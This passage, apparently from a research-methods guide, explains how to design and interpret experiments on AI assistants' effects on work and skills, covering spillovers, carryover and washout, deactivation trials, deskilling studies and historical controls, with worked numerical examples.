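A cluster trial compares groups in which everyone has AI with groups in which nobody does. It measures the total effect but can't separate the effect of people's own use from that of their colleagues' use. To separate them, researchers can vary the share of people treated in each group. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference*, analyse trials in which researchers randomly choose this share for each group and then randomly choose which members to treat.

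Suppose 30 teams of ten analysts write memos. Nobody gets the assistant in ten of the teams, half of each team gets it in another ten, and everyone gets it in the last ten. The table gives average scores for two possible workplaces.

| | Nobody has AI | Half have it: those without | Half have it: those with | Everyone has AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users share what AI tells them | 60 | 65 | 73 | 75 |
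| Users stop helping colleagues | 60 | 55 | 73 | 70 |

In the first workplace, the direct effect of having the assistant in a half-treated team is 73 − 65 = 8 points. The spillover to colleagues without it is 65 − 60 = 5 points. Those who have it gain another 2 points when the rest of the team gets it too. These add up to the total effect:

5 + 8 + 2 = 15 = 75 − 60

In the second workplace, the direct effect is 18 points. But colleagues without the assistant lose 5 points, and users lose 3 when everyone has it, because nobody discusses drafts any more. The total effect is −5 + 18 − 3 = 10 points.

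An ordinary trial gives the assistant to half of each team and compares the two halves, so it measures only the direct effect. It would measure 8 points in the first workplace, where the total effect is 15, and 18 in the second, where the total effect is 10. A manager using these results to decide whether to buy the assistant for everyone would therefore rank the two workplaces in the wrong order. The data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the trial has no team without AI for comparison.

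Baird and colleagues show that the better a design can identify spillovers, the less power it has to detect an average effect. Suppose that, in this example, a fifth of the variation in scores is between teams, and an ordinary trial with the same 300 people would have a margin of error of 3 points. Varying the share of people treated across teams would raise the margin to about 5 points for the direct effect, 7 for the total effect and slightly more than 7 for the spillover to people without AI. The trial would probably detect the 15-point total effect in the first workplace but miss the 5-point spillover. Someone who needs only the total effect would do better with a plain cluster trial that leaves out the half-treated teams.

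All of this arithmetic assumes that people affect only members of their own group. *Experimentation for homogeneous policy change* (2021) uses the standard name for this, partial interference. The assumption is reasonable for teams in different cities, but less so for teams on one floor that share AI-written templates, or for classes whose pupils meet at lunch.

### Effects on the whole society

No group in a trial is large enough to contain the effects of AI on an entire economy. A team that gives up AI for a year still sells to customers who use it, competes with firms that use it and hires people who studied with it. More participants or larger clusters wouldn't help, because every cluster belongs to the same society.

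Falling prices are the clearest reason a trial's results may not hold once everyone has an assistant. Suppose a freelance analyst writes ten memos a month at $400 each, and an assistant lets her write fifteen. In a trial, her income rises from $4,000 to $6,000. If every analyst gets the same assistant and the price of a memo falls to $270, she earns only $4,050. The trial measures her increased output correctly but is of little use for predicting her future income. Most of the benefit goes to her clients, who aren't in the trial.

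Standards can also shift. An employer who reads polished AI-assisted applications all day may think less of an unaided one that would have seemed good in 2021. If a trial asks such employers to judge both kinds of application, it measures the penalty for not using AI today. That penalty may be large even if AI has made nobody more likely to find work, since the number of jobs hasn't changed.

Job content changes too. An analyst who once spent her mornings collecting figures may now spend them checking figures that an assistant has collected. Taking the assistant away doesn't restore the deadlines, junior staff and smaller number of memos that came with her old job. Trials that hand out AI before a firm has reorganised around it have the same limit. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, suggests that larger productivity effects may depend on widespread adoption and more integrated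 use by teams, which the Copilot trial could not test.

The web itself may change as sites lose readers to AI summaries. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates what happened to Wikipedia when Google made the summaries a default part of search in the United States. Xu and colleagues report its result as a fall of about 15% in traffic to English articles. The estimate uses articles in other languages to represent what would have happened without the summaries, but Agarwal and Sen point out that something else may have affected the two sets of articles differently at the time. Their own randomized experiment, which hid the summaries from 374 people, avoids that problem. But it can't show what publishers stop writing when they lose readers, because those articles would be missing for everyone in the experiment.

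## Taking AI away from regular users

When almost everyone who could join a study already uses AI, researchers can randomly assign some participants to stop, but their earlier use may still affect them. Drug researchers face a similar problem when patients switch or stop treatments. They usually wait for the earlier treatment's effects to wear off, which requires knowing how long those effects last.

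### Washout in drug trials

In a crossover trial, every participant gets both treatments, one after the other, in random order. This design needs fewer participants than comparing separate groups. Its weakness is carryover, which a US government guide quoted in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) defines as "the tendency for treatment effects to linger beyond the crossover".

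Drug researchers guard against carryover with a washout, a period without treatment that lets the first drug's effects fade. They can decide how long it should last by measuring how quickly the drug leaves the body. If half of it leaves every day, about 3% is left after five days. Donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, has a half-life of about 70 hours, so the same reduction takes about two weeks.

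There is no known rate at which skills and habits fade. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) recommends basing the length of a washout on subject knowledge, such as how quickly a drug clears or how long people take to adapt psychologically, but warns that time alone may not undo lasting changes in behaviour. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) finds it more credible to assume no carryover when a treatment is short-acting than when people get used to it or tire.

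AI researchers have no half-life to guide them, and they have chosen very different gaps between conditions. *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) describes a crossover with a 15-minute break between programming tasks. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), participants checked software requirements with and without ChatGPT, with a week in between. The gap was 28 days in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), and 17 of the 68 participants did not return for the second session.

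These gaps can remove only the effects of using AI in the first session. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day between sessions a week apart hasn't had a week's washout. This probably happened in the requirements study, where participants seem to have used their own accounts, since the ChatGPT models available to them depended on their subscriptions.

### What carryover does to the result

Suppose people score 60 on a task without AI and 70 with it, so the true effect is 10 points. Using AI also has a carryover effect, lowering scores by 4 points in the next unaided period, perhaps because people have got used to quick answers. Half the participants use AI first and half use it second.

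| Order | First period | Second period | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 70 with AI | 56 without | 14 |
| AI second | 60 without | 70 with AI | 10 |
| Average | | | 12 |

The trial reports 12 points instead of 10. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, give the general formula:

reported effect = true effect + ½ × (carryover into the AI period − carryover into the unaided period)

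Here that is 10 + ½ × (0 − (−4)) = 12. If carryover is equal in both orders, it does not bias the result, because the two terms cancel out.

Now suppose everyone already has the −4 effect from daily AI use when they arrive, and a laboratory session adds nothing to it.

| Order | First period | Second period | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 70 with AI | 56 without | 14 |
| AI second | 56 without | 70 with AI | 14 |
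| Average | | | 14 |

Randomizing the order can't help, because every unaided period now follows AI use. Two separate groups would also differ by 14 points, 4 more than in a comparison with people who never had AI. If using AI instead left people 4 points better at working alone, the two trials would show differences of 8 and 6 points.

### Why testing for carryover first doesn't work

Many researchers test for carryover before they choose an analysis. In the first table, AI adds 10 points in the first period (70 − 60) and 14 in the second (70 − 56), so they would test whether the difference between 10 and 14 could be due to chance. If the result is significant, they discard the second period and compare the two groups on the first alone; otherwise, they use both periods. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* followed this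 procedure, with two separate tests.

Statisticians have criticised the test for carryover for decades. It compares different people with each other, so it lacks the precision that makes the crossover design attractive. In 1980, Byron Brown gave an example in which detecting a harmful amount of carryover took ten times as many participants as detecting the treatment effect with two ordinary groups. A trial large enough to test reliably for carryover usually wouldn't have needed a crossover design. The medical annotation study found no significant carryover, but only 51 people remained in the analysis, so this is weak evidence that there was none.

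Choosing the analysis by a test also makes the final margin of error too narrow. Peter Freeman showed this in 1989 for a simple statistical model, and Liu and Zhang extend his result. They recalculated a survey experiment in which 453 Americans gave their views on government spending, described as "welfare" in one period and "assistance to the poor" in the other. With the two-step procedure, intervals that should contain the true effect 95% of the time would contain it 92% of the time with no carryover, but only 43% with a carryover gap of 0.19 points on the three-point scale.

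Liu and Zhang recommend using knowledge of the subject to argue that carryover is equal, then reporting how large a gap in carryover would overturn the conclusion. If the trial that reported 12 points has a standard error of 2, the effect would stay statistically significant until the gap reached about 16 points. A reader can therefore be confident that AI helped, though not that it helped by 12 points. In eight social science papers that Liu and Zhang examined, the gap averaged about 35% of the estimated effect and would have had to reach about 117% to remove significance. But most of those experiments changed little more than what people read, so they are a poor guide to carryover from AI. This kind of analysis also can't detect the 4 points that everyone brings from daily life, because they create no gap between the orders.

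### Withdrawal symptoms

Medicine also has a design for people who already take the treatment. In a randomized withdrawal trial, everyone takes the drug for some weeks, and researchers then randomly assign those who have improved to continue or to switch to a placebo. If more people relapse on the placebo, they conclude that the drug was working.

The conclusion can be wrong if stopping the drug causes symptoms of its own. People who suddenly stop some antidepressants may become anxious, irritable and unable to sleep, and researchers using a questionnaire can easily mistake these symptoms for a return of the illness. Suppose 40% of patients on the placebo appear to relapse, compared with 20% of those who continue the drug. If a quarter of the apparent relapses on the placebo are withdrawal symptoms, the drug prevents relapse in 10% of patients, not 20%. Researchers can lower the dose gradually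 and count relapses only after withdrawal symptoms should have passed.

A regular AI user may go through something similar. In the memo example, she scores 52 without AI but would have scored 60 if she had never used it. Perhaps 5 of the missing 8 points come from the disruption of the first few days, when she has to remember how to search and misjudges how long things take, and only 3 come from weaker writing. A one-afternoon trial would count all 8 as a benefit of the assistant. Giving participants some practice without AI before the first test, much as doctors taper a dose, could reduce this disruption.

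In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked 11 frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to avoid AI chatbots for four consecutive working days. They excluded one participant from the analysis for not following the rules. The other ten wrote in an online diary whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, making 200 entries in total, and gave an interview afterwards. Participants relied on willpower at first, and the researchers suggested a blocking extension only to those who found it hard to abstain.

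Some participants postponed their work. One, who planned to start after the study ended, said, "I've been putting things off." Others lowered their standards, including a student who stopped perfecting her English emails to her professor. Several found it tiring to think of search terms. Participants also underestimated how long tasks would take, and one worked overtime to catch up. They felt that asking a person for help burdened that person, although some who did it found people more helpful than a chatbot.

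Postponed work is a particular problem for productivity studies. If someone who normally finishes eight tasks a week delays two until AI is available again, a study that counts only the AI-free week will find a 25% drop in output. Some of that drop is a change in timing, and the next week's output will look too high. Researchers should either assign fixed tasks and deadlines or keep counting after people get AI back.

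Participants also had positive reactions, describing a clearer understanding of their work and a stronger sense that it was their own. But Oh and colleagues chose people who depended heavily on AI, and they measured experiences rather than performance. All ten participants believed that AI had impeded their skills. This is a reason to test those skills, but it can't replace a test.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

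Economists have used deactivation experiments to study how Facebook affects its users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues report a Stanford-led trial that applied the method to AI assistants. They argue that such experiments may become increasingly necessary, because trials that introduce people to AI need people who don't already use it.

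The researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific. To qualify, people had to have ChatGPT as their main assistant, use it for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly with Chrome, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers invited 1,250 people who qualified, and 625 entered the trial. Of these, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

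The study randomly assigned 306 people to go fourteen days without AI and 319 to go one day without it, balancing the groups on how heavily and how long people had used ChatGPT. The one-day group served as the control. Its short break was meant to make the study's purpose less obvious and to keep dropout rates similar between the groups. Participants received $22.25 for completing all the surveys, plus a bonus for complying of $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group.

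A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone. For other companies' phone apps, the researchers relied on participants' own reports. Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had followed the rules throughout. A single message counted as a violation, so many of those who broke the rules may still have used much less AI than usual.

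The final survey reached 86% of the two-week group but, unexpectedly, only 74% of the one-day group, probably because people who had finished their single day had less money at stake. Zhao and colleagues used statistical models to adjust for this and found similar results when they gave more weight to participants who resembled those who had dropped out. These methods work only if participants' recorded characteristics explain who dropped out.

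Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (*p* = 0.03). That would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also reported meeting more people in person and having more social support. The gap in daily social contact widened over the fortnight. Mood, general well-being and hours worked did not differ significantly between the groups.

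In 8% of the written answers about social life, participants explained the change by saying they had turned to friends, family or colleagues for something they would otherwise have asked an AI. People who lose AI in a performance study may therefore get more human help than they did before, and some of those helpers will use AI.

The loneliness result is only suggestive. Participants rated their own loneliness and knew whether they had given up AI, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. The uneven dropout could also explain an effect this small. Lee's method would leave out about 36 of the 263 people remaining in the two-week group. If individual changes in loneliness followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, this would shift the group's average by about 0.15 in either direction. The estimate would then lie between −0.25 and +0.05, before allowing for sampling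 error.

Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, 442 people answered another survey. The two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. It also reported feeling more competent and more in control of life, differences that had not been significant when the restriction ended. People in this group said they were using AI less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference.

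Giving up AI can therefore have carryover effects too. If Zhao and colleagues had run a crossover with two weeks of ordinary AI use as the washout, those who abstained first would apparently still have been less lonely at the start of the second period than before they gave up AI. The effects on performance might be different, but the experiment didn't test skill.

### What AI use leaves behind

Several experiments have tested people without AI shortly after giving it to them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest losses. In its first experiment, 354 Prolific participants worked on fraction problems. For the first 12 problems, one group had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant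 without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Part of that 17-point gap probably came from how the researchers excluded people. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test with the assistant's answers. They kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the control group, so the weaker participants who remained were mainly in the AI group.

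Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment with 667 people, where a test before the AI session decided whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 6 points, with the AI group at 71% and the control group at 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%. The experiments are good evidence that a short session with an assistant that readily gives answers can lower performance straight afterwards. It is less clear that participants lost any skill, because the control group had just practised on a dozen similar problems and those who copied answers had missed that practice.

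By the crossover formula, a 6-point loss right after AI use would inflate the estimated effect by 3 points. It's unclear whether a short break would prevent this, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and don't know whether the loss lasts hours or days.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite at Middlebury College in the United States. In supervised sessions, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI. About 70% of the students allowed to use it did, most often to have concepts explained. Everyone then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which scored 56.3%.

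A week later, in a second test without AI, the advantage was 3.9 points (*p* = 0.07), and essays written without AI were 0.24 standard deviations better. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate explains about a fifth of the 7.2 points. Nobody broke the rules in the second test, so the later advantage doesn't have this problem, though it is less precise.

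The two teams set different tasks. Middlebury students had to learn something new, knew that a test was coming and could earn lottery tickets for correct answers. In the fraction experiments, pay didn't depend on the answers, and the assistant supplied them on request. How people used AI also seems to matter. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Middlebury students who had AI write for them also did worse a week later than those who used it as a tutor. But people chose how to use AI, so these results may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

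Other results are just as mixed. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI improved performance while it was available but made no reliable difference in later rounds without it. Cruces and colleagues also found no loss after removing the assistant from their business task. Contractor and Reyes cite two other experiments. In one, developers who learned a programming library with AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it. In the other, an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

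These are all effects of recent, mostly brief use. More than 80% of Middlebury's students already used AI when the experiment took place, so both groups had already been exposed to it. The experiment measured the effect of one more session. Some control students may have learned less than usual because they had to study without their normal tools.

### Endoscopists after months of AI

A 2025 study of colonoscopies provides evidence about longer use. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which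 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was not randomized, so the second group of patients may have differed from the first. The season or other changes at the clinics could also have affected the results. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings. In a letter responding to the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when software reliably does one part. Budzyń's team replied that they meant the study to generate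 hypotheses, not settle the question.

The same reply raised the possibility that doctors in the control groups of trials had become worse at working without the software, which would exaggerate its benefit. If doctors using AI found adenomas in 30% of patients, the software would appear to add 1.6 percentage points compared with the Polish doctors' original 28.4%, but 7.6 points compared with their later 22.4%.

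A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
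| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. But the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish drop. The inexperienced doctors were still learning. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, and ordinary progress over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

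The Polish study also tested doctors while they were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian study tested them after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish figures resemble results from a trial that takes AI away from regular users for an afternoon, and the Norwegian figures resemble results from a trial after a washout period. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may simply not have relied on AI much, since it never improved their detection rate.

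Two other studies offer evidence against lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe Japanese research by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although doctors' growing experience could again have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study, found that trainees taught with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those taught without it.

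The evidence does not settle whether years of using chatbots make people better or worse at working without them, or by how much. The 8-point loss in the memo example is only an illustration. A designer who takes AI away from regular users should work out what the results would mean if past use had worsened, improved or not changed their unaided work, rather than assume that the control group's scores are too low.

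### Measuring recovery during abstinence

Withdrawal identifies the effect of having AI now, compared with having stopped a certain time ago, for regular users who are willing to stop. The definition of the estimand should include that length of time, because one day without AI and four weeks without AI are different control conditions. A study that tests people only once can't show how much the difference matters.

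Researchers can use repeated tests. Suppose they randomly assign regular users either to give up AI for four weeks or to carry on as usual. Both groups write four memos without AI, on days 1, 7, 14 and 28. The second group is necessary because people may improve just by repeating the test. With the new assistant, regular users would score 75.

| Day | Carried on using AI, tested without it | Gave up AI, tested without it | Recovery | Effect of AI after subtracting recovery |
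|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 | 0 | 23 |
| 7 | 53 | 56 | 3 | 20 |
| 14 | 54 | 59 | 5 | 18 |
| 28 | 54 | 59 | 5 | 18 |

By the second week, the people who gave up AI have recovered 5 points, and the effect of AI has fallen from 23 points to 18. A trial that tested people only on the first day would have counted those 5 points as a benefit of the assistant. The table also shows that a two-week washout would be long enough for this task, while one week would be too short. Drug researchers get this information from blood samples.

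Scores that have stopped rising don't prove that people have returned to where they would have been without AI. In this example, someone who had never used AI would score 60, but the recovered score is only 57 after subtracting the gains from repeated testing. The last 3 points might return after a year of practice, or never. The trial couldn't detect this gap because it includes no one who has never used AI.

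Slow recovery is also hard to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the researchers analyse each test separately, they need about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point recovery, and almost 1,600 per group for a 1-point recovery. More frequent testing helps to separate recovery from random variation, but not from a trend that was already under way. *Testing for carryover effects after cessation of treatments*, which simulated trials of blood pressure treatment, found that several rules for detecting carryover in crossover trials gave too many false alarms. More frequent measurement brought the error rate closer to its target when there was no underlying trend. A group that keeps using AI is therefore worth including, because researchers can use it to measure any trend that both groups share.

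Zhao and colleagues' experiment had most of what such a trial needs. Both groups answered five surveys, from just before the intervention to its end, and after the first day the control group could use AI as usual. The experiment could have measured skills as well as loneliness by adding a ten-minute writing task to each survey and using the extension to block AI for everyone during the task.

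## Using results from before AI assistants were common

In the memo example, the new assistant's full effect of 15 points is measured from the score of someone who has never used AI, which is 60. A trial that takes AI away from regular users can't supply that baseline, because they score 52 without it. People who wrote the same memo in 2021 could supply it, if somebody kept their results. They would be a historical control, a comparison group whose results were recorded before the study. Recruitment would also be easier, since nobody in the new study would have to work without AI. The drawback is that other things besides AI have changed since 2021.

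### When medicine accepts historical controls

Drug companies use historical controls mostly for rare and serious diseases. Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, identified 45 treatments outside cancer that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2000 and 2019 with the help of external controls, which are comparison data from outside the randomized groups. In 44% of cases the data came from past patient records or similar sources, and in 11% from an earlier trial. (Some of the authors worked for the drug company BioMarin, and they argue for wider use of the method.)

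Another 33% compared patients with their own condition before treatment. An AI study could likewise compare an analyst's new memos with the ones she wrote in 2021. This removes differences between people, but it works better for a disease that stays the same without treatment than for an analyst, whose memos may have changed because she has five more years of experience.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), still listed as a draft in March 2026, allows historical controls when doctors know a disease's course well and the disease doesn't improve without treatment. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, for example, so shrinkage is good evidence that a cancer drug works. In many other situations, the FDA thinks an externally controlled trial is unlikely to give a credible result and advises a different design. It expects external controls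 to be more convincing when the effect is large. Peto and Pike's *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* gives the extreme case of a treatment that cures almost everyone who would previously have died.

An AI study comes close to that case if hardly anyone could do the task before AI assistants. If 5 of 76 novices finished without AI in 2021 and 60 of 77 finish with a new assistant, better schooling can't plausibly explain the difference. Most measured effects of AI are much smaller.

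The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has no specific guidance on external controls and expects to adopt a paper on them by the second quarter of 2027, according to its *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026). After a workshop in November 2025, EMA reported broad agreement that external controls can support a decision but can't replace randomized evidence.

*Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, a review of trials in childhood cancer, concludes that historically controlled studies are biased in favour of the new treatment. If care improves every year, today's untreated patients do better than earlier ones, so a comparison with the earlier ones makes any new drug look good. Results can differ even between consecutive trials by one organisation. When Britain's Medical Research Council used a leukaemia treatment from one trial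 as the control in the next, its results differed by more than chance would easily explain.

### Pocock's conditions in an AI study

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions for an acceptable historical control group. Harton, Segal and colleagues quote them in full in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (2021). Pocock intended the conditions for combining old controls with new randomized ones, so a study that relies on old controls alone needs to meet them at least as well.

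| Pocock's condition | What it requires of an AI study |
|---|---|
| The old controls received the same, precisely defined treatment | The same permitted tools, time limit and instructions |
| They took part in a recent study with the same entry requirements | The same recruitment rules, applied not long ago |
| Both studies evaluated the treatment in the same way | The same task, scoring guide and standard of grading |
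| Important patient characteristics had similar distributions | Similar ability, education, experience and motivation |
| The same organisation and largely the same investigators ran both | The same team, setting, pay and supervision |
| Nothing else suggests that results would differ | No relevant change in schooling, software or the web |

Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) note in *Summarising salient information on historical controls* that old data only occasionally meet these conditions exactly. The second condition creates a dilemma for AI research, because a control group from before ChatGPT is now at least four years old, while the members of a more recent one had probably used AI already. The 76 control participants in the Active Site laboratory trial worked without AI in the summer of 2025, but most were undergraduates, and Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of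 training with AI models before randomly assigning them to groups. Their results can represent novices who are temporarily without AI, but not novices who never had it.

The third condition covers easily overlooked details, such as how a study treats people who drop out. In the same trial, 55.3% of the control group succeeded at growing cells, but the rate was 62.5% among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. If a later study excluded dropouts and used the 55.3% for comparison, an assistant that had no effect could appear to add about 7 percentage points.

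Pay deserves more attention than Pocock gave it, because it can affect how fast people work but not how fast a tumour shrinks. METR paid developers two-thirds less per hour in its second trial than in its first, which is one reason to be wary of comparing the two.

Researchers can sometimes repair a mismatch between old and new data. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (Pan, 2026) recommends sorting old data into usable, repairable and unusable before checking whether the old and new results agree. In one example, a new cancer trial measures patients' response after two rounds of treatment, while an old study reported the best response over four. Researchers can work out the response after two rounds if the old study kept its dates and measurements, but not if it kept only the best response. Similarly, an AI researcher is much better off with the old memos than with only their scores.

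The FDA also wants researchers to choose the control group before the trial begins and to record every data source they considered. Otherwise, a researcher who finds three old groups with completion rates of 3%, 7% and 12% could pick the 3% group, making the effect of AI look 9 points larger than it would with the 12% group.

### What else has changed since 2021

Graders' standards may also have changed. Someone who reads polished AI-assisted memos every day may give 54 points to a memo that earned 60 in 2021. If she gives a new AI-assisted memo 75, comparing it with the old score understates the difference as 15 points instead of 21. To avoid this, today's graders can mark old and new memos in random order, without knowing which is which. They may still recognise an old memo from its out-of-date facts, so tasks that don't depend on recent events work better.

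Publishing a task creates a different problem, because new participants can then search for the answers online and an AI model may have learned them in training. Participants tested in 2021 had neither advantage. Suppose an assistant raises scores by 25 points on a published task and by 15 on a similar task that the researchers kept private. The 10-point difference, which they could not have seen without the private task, may come from leaked answers.

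Software and teaching have changed as well. A spreadsheet or code editor from 2026 may save time even with its AI features switched off, and a degree course may now teach a method that participants in 2021 had to look up. Researchers can install the old software on study laptops, but they have no similar way to remove differences in what participants were taught.

The pandemic makes it harder to choose a starting year. The most recent university results from before ChatGPT come from students whose teaching and exams had been disrupted. Results from 2019 avoid that problem, but comparing 20-year-olds from 2019 with 20-year-olds in 2026 mixes the effect of AI with the effect of school closures, which the 2026 group went through at about 14.

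The two studies may also attract different volunteers. A 2021 study of memo writing attracted people willing to write memos, while a study that offers a new AI model may attract people curious about AI, who may be better or worse writers. Matching participants on education and test scores helps only with differences that both studies recorded.

Statisticians use the term drift for the combined effect of changes between the old results and the new study. Comparing a new drug with results from old trials tends to make the drug look better than it is, because care usually improves over time. In AI studies, drift could bias the comparison in either direction. AI would look less useful if graders had become stricter since the old results were collected, and more useful if answers had leaked.

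### University grades before and after ChatGPT

A study at the University of Michigan illustrates how difficult it is to separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether students were getting higher grades by letting AI do their work, using data on 72,730 course offerings and 138,386 students between autumn 2016 and autumn 2025.

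Grades might have risen without AI, so comparing earlier and later years would not have been enough to show AI's effect. The researchers calculated the share of each course's final grade that came from work students could do with AI unsupervised, such as take-home essays and problem sets. They used a language model to extract this information from 36,357 syllabuses and checked its accuracy against 525 labels that human readers had agreed on. They then tested whether grades rose more in courses with a lot of such work than in courses that relied on supervised exams. This difference-in-differences design removes any change that affected both kinds of course equally.

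The pandemic did not affect them equally. In 2020 and 2021 most courses moved online and set more work that students could have done with AI, and the return to normal was still uneven when ChatGPT appeared. These invented average grades show why that matters:

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses with mostly take-home work | 3.20 | 3.35 | 3.30 |
| Courses with mostly supervised exams | 3.10 | 3.30 | 3.20 |
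| Gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If the pandemic's effects had disappeared by 2024, the right comparison is with 2019, and ChatGPT made no difference to the gap. If they had persisted in full, the right comparison is with 2021, and ChatGPT widened the gap by 0.05 points.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues made each assumption in turn and treated the two results as bounds. The first assumption gave an effect indistinguishable from zero, and the second gave a small positive effect. They rule out an average effect of more than 0.11 points on the four-point scale, which is less than half the step from B− to B. They compare this with a study of about 36,000 students at an Israeli university, which found that AI raised grades by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses based on take-home work. That effect was no longer significant when the analysis included only courses that had kept the same type of assessment.

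AI may have affected grades despite the Michigan result. Students can also use AI to prepare for a supervised exam, and if this raised grades in all courses equally, the design would cancel it out. Instructors have also reduced the share of the grade that depends on unsupervised work since it peaked during the pandemic, which may have kept grades from rising. And a student's grade could stay the same while she learned more or less than before.

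Simple before-and-after comparisons are harder to interpret. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) reports that the average course grade rose from 2.96 before spring 2023 to 3.00 afterwards, while the failure rate fell from 3.96% to 2.57%. Both changes are statistically significant, but ordinary grade inflation could explain changes of this size.

In other cases the outcome can't change much. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) found no significant difference in assignment scores across several years of students, including a group from before generative AI. But students could resubmit a program until it passed all the tests, so scores were high every year. The earlier students could also get help from teaching assistants, classmates and websites.

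### How much drift would overturn a result?

Suppose a new study has 77 novices attempt the Active Site tasks with an AI model, and 15 finish (19.5%). In the earlier internet-only group, 5 of 76 finished (6.6%). The gap is 12.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 24.

Suppose novices have since become better at these tasks, so that 11.6% would finish today without AI, a rise of 5 points. The gap would shrink to 7.9 points, and its interval would run from about −3 to 19 even if we knew the size of the rise exactly. A rise of only 3 points would bring zero into the interval, and the study could not detect that rise because everyone in it has AI.

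The right gap to use depends on why novices improved. If better teaching or better videos explain the 5 points, only 7.9 points come from the AI model. If novices improved because they had learned from AI assistants, today's novices would lose 7.9 points without the model, and 12.9 points is their total gain from AI since the earlier trial. A report should give both figures and the amount of drift that would change its conclusion.

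### Counting old controls at a reduced weight

Researchers can reduce their dependence on old data by also recruiting a small new control group. Because they assign the new participants at random, the comparison among those participants is fair. *Stratified Randomization Incorporating Historical Control Data* (2026) calls this a hybrid control design and notes that combining the old and new controls is valid only if they are interchangeable.

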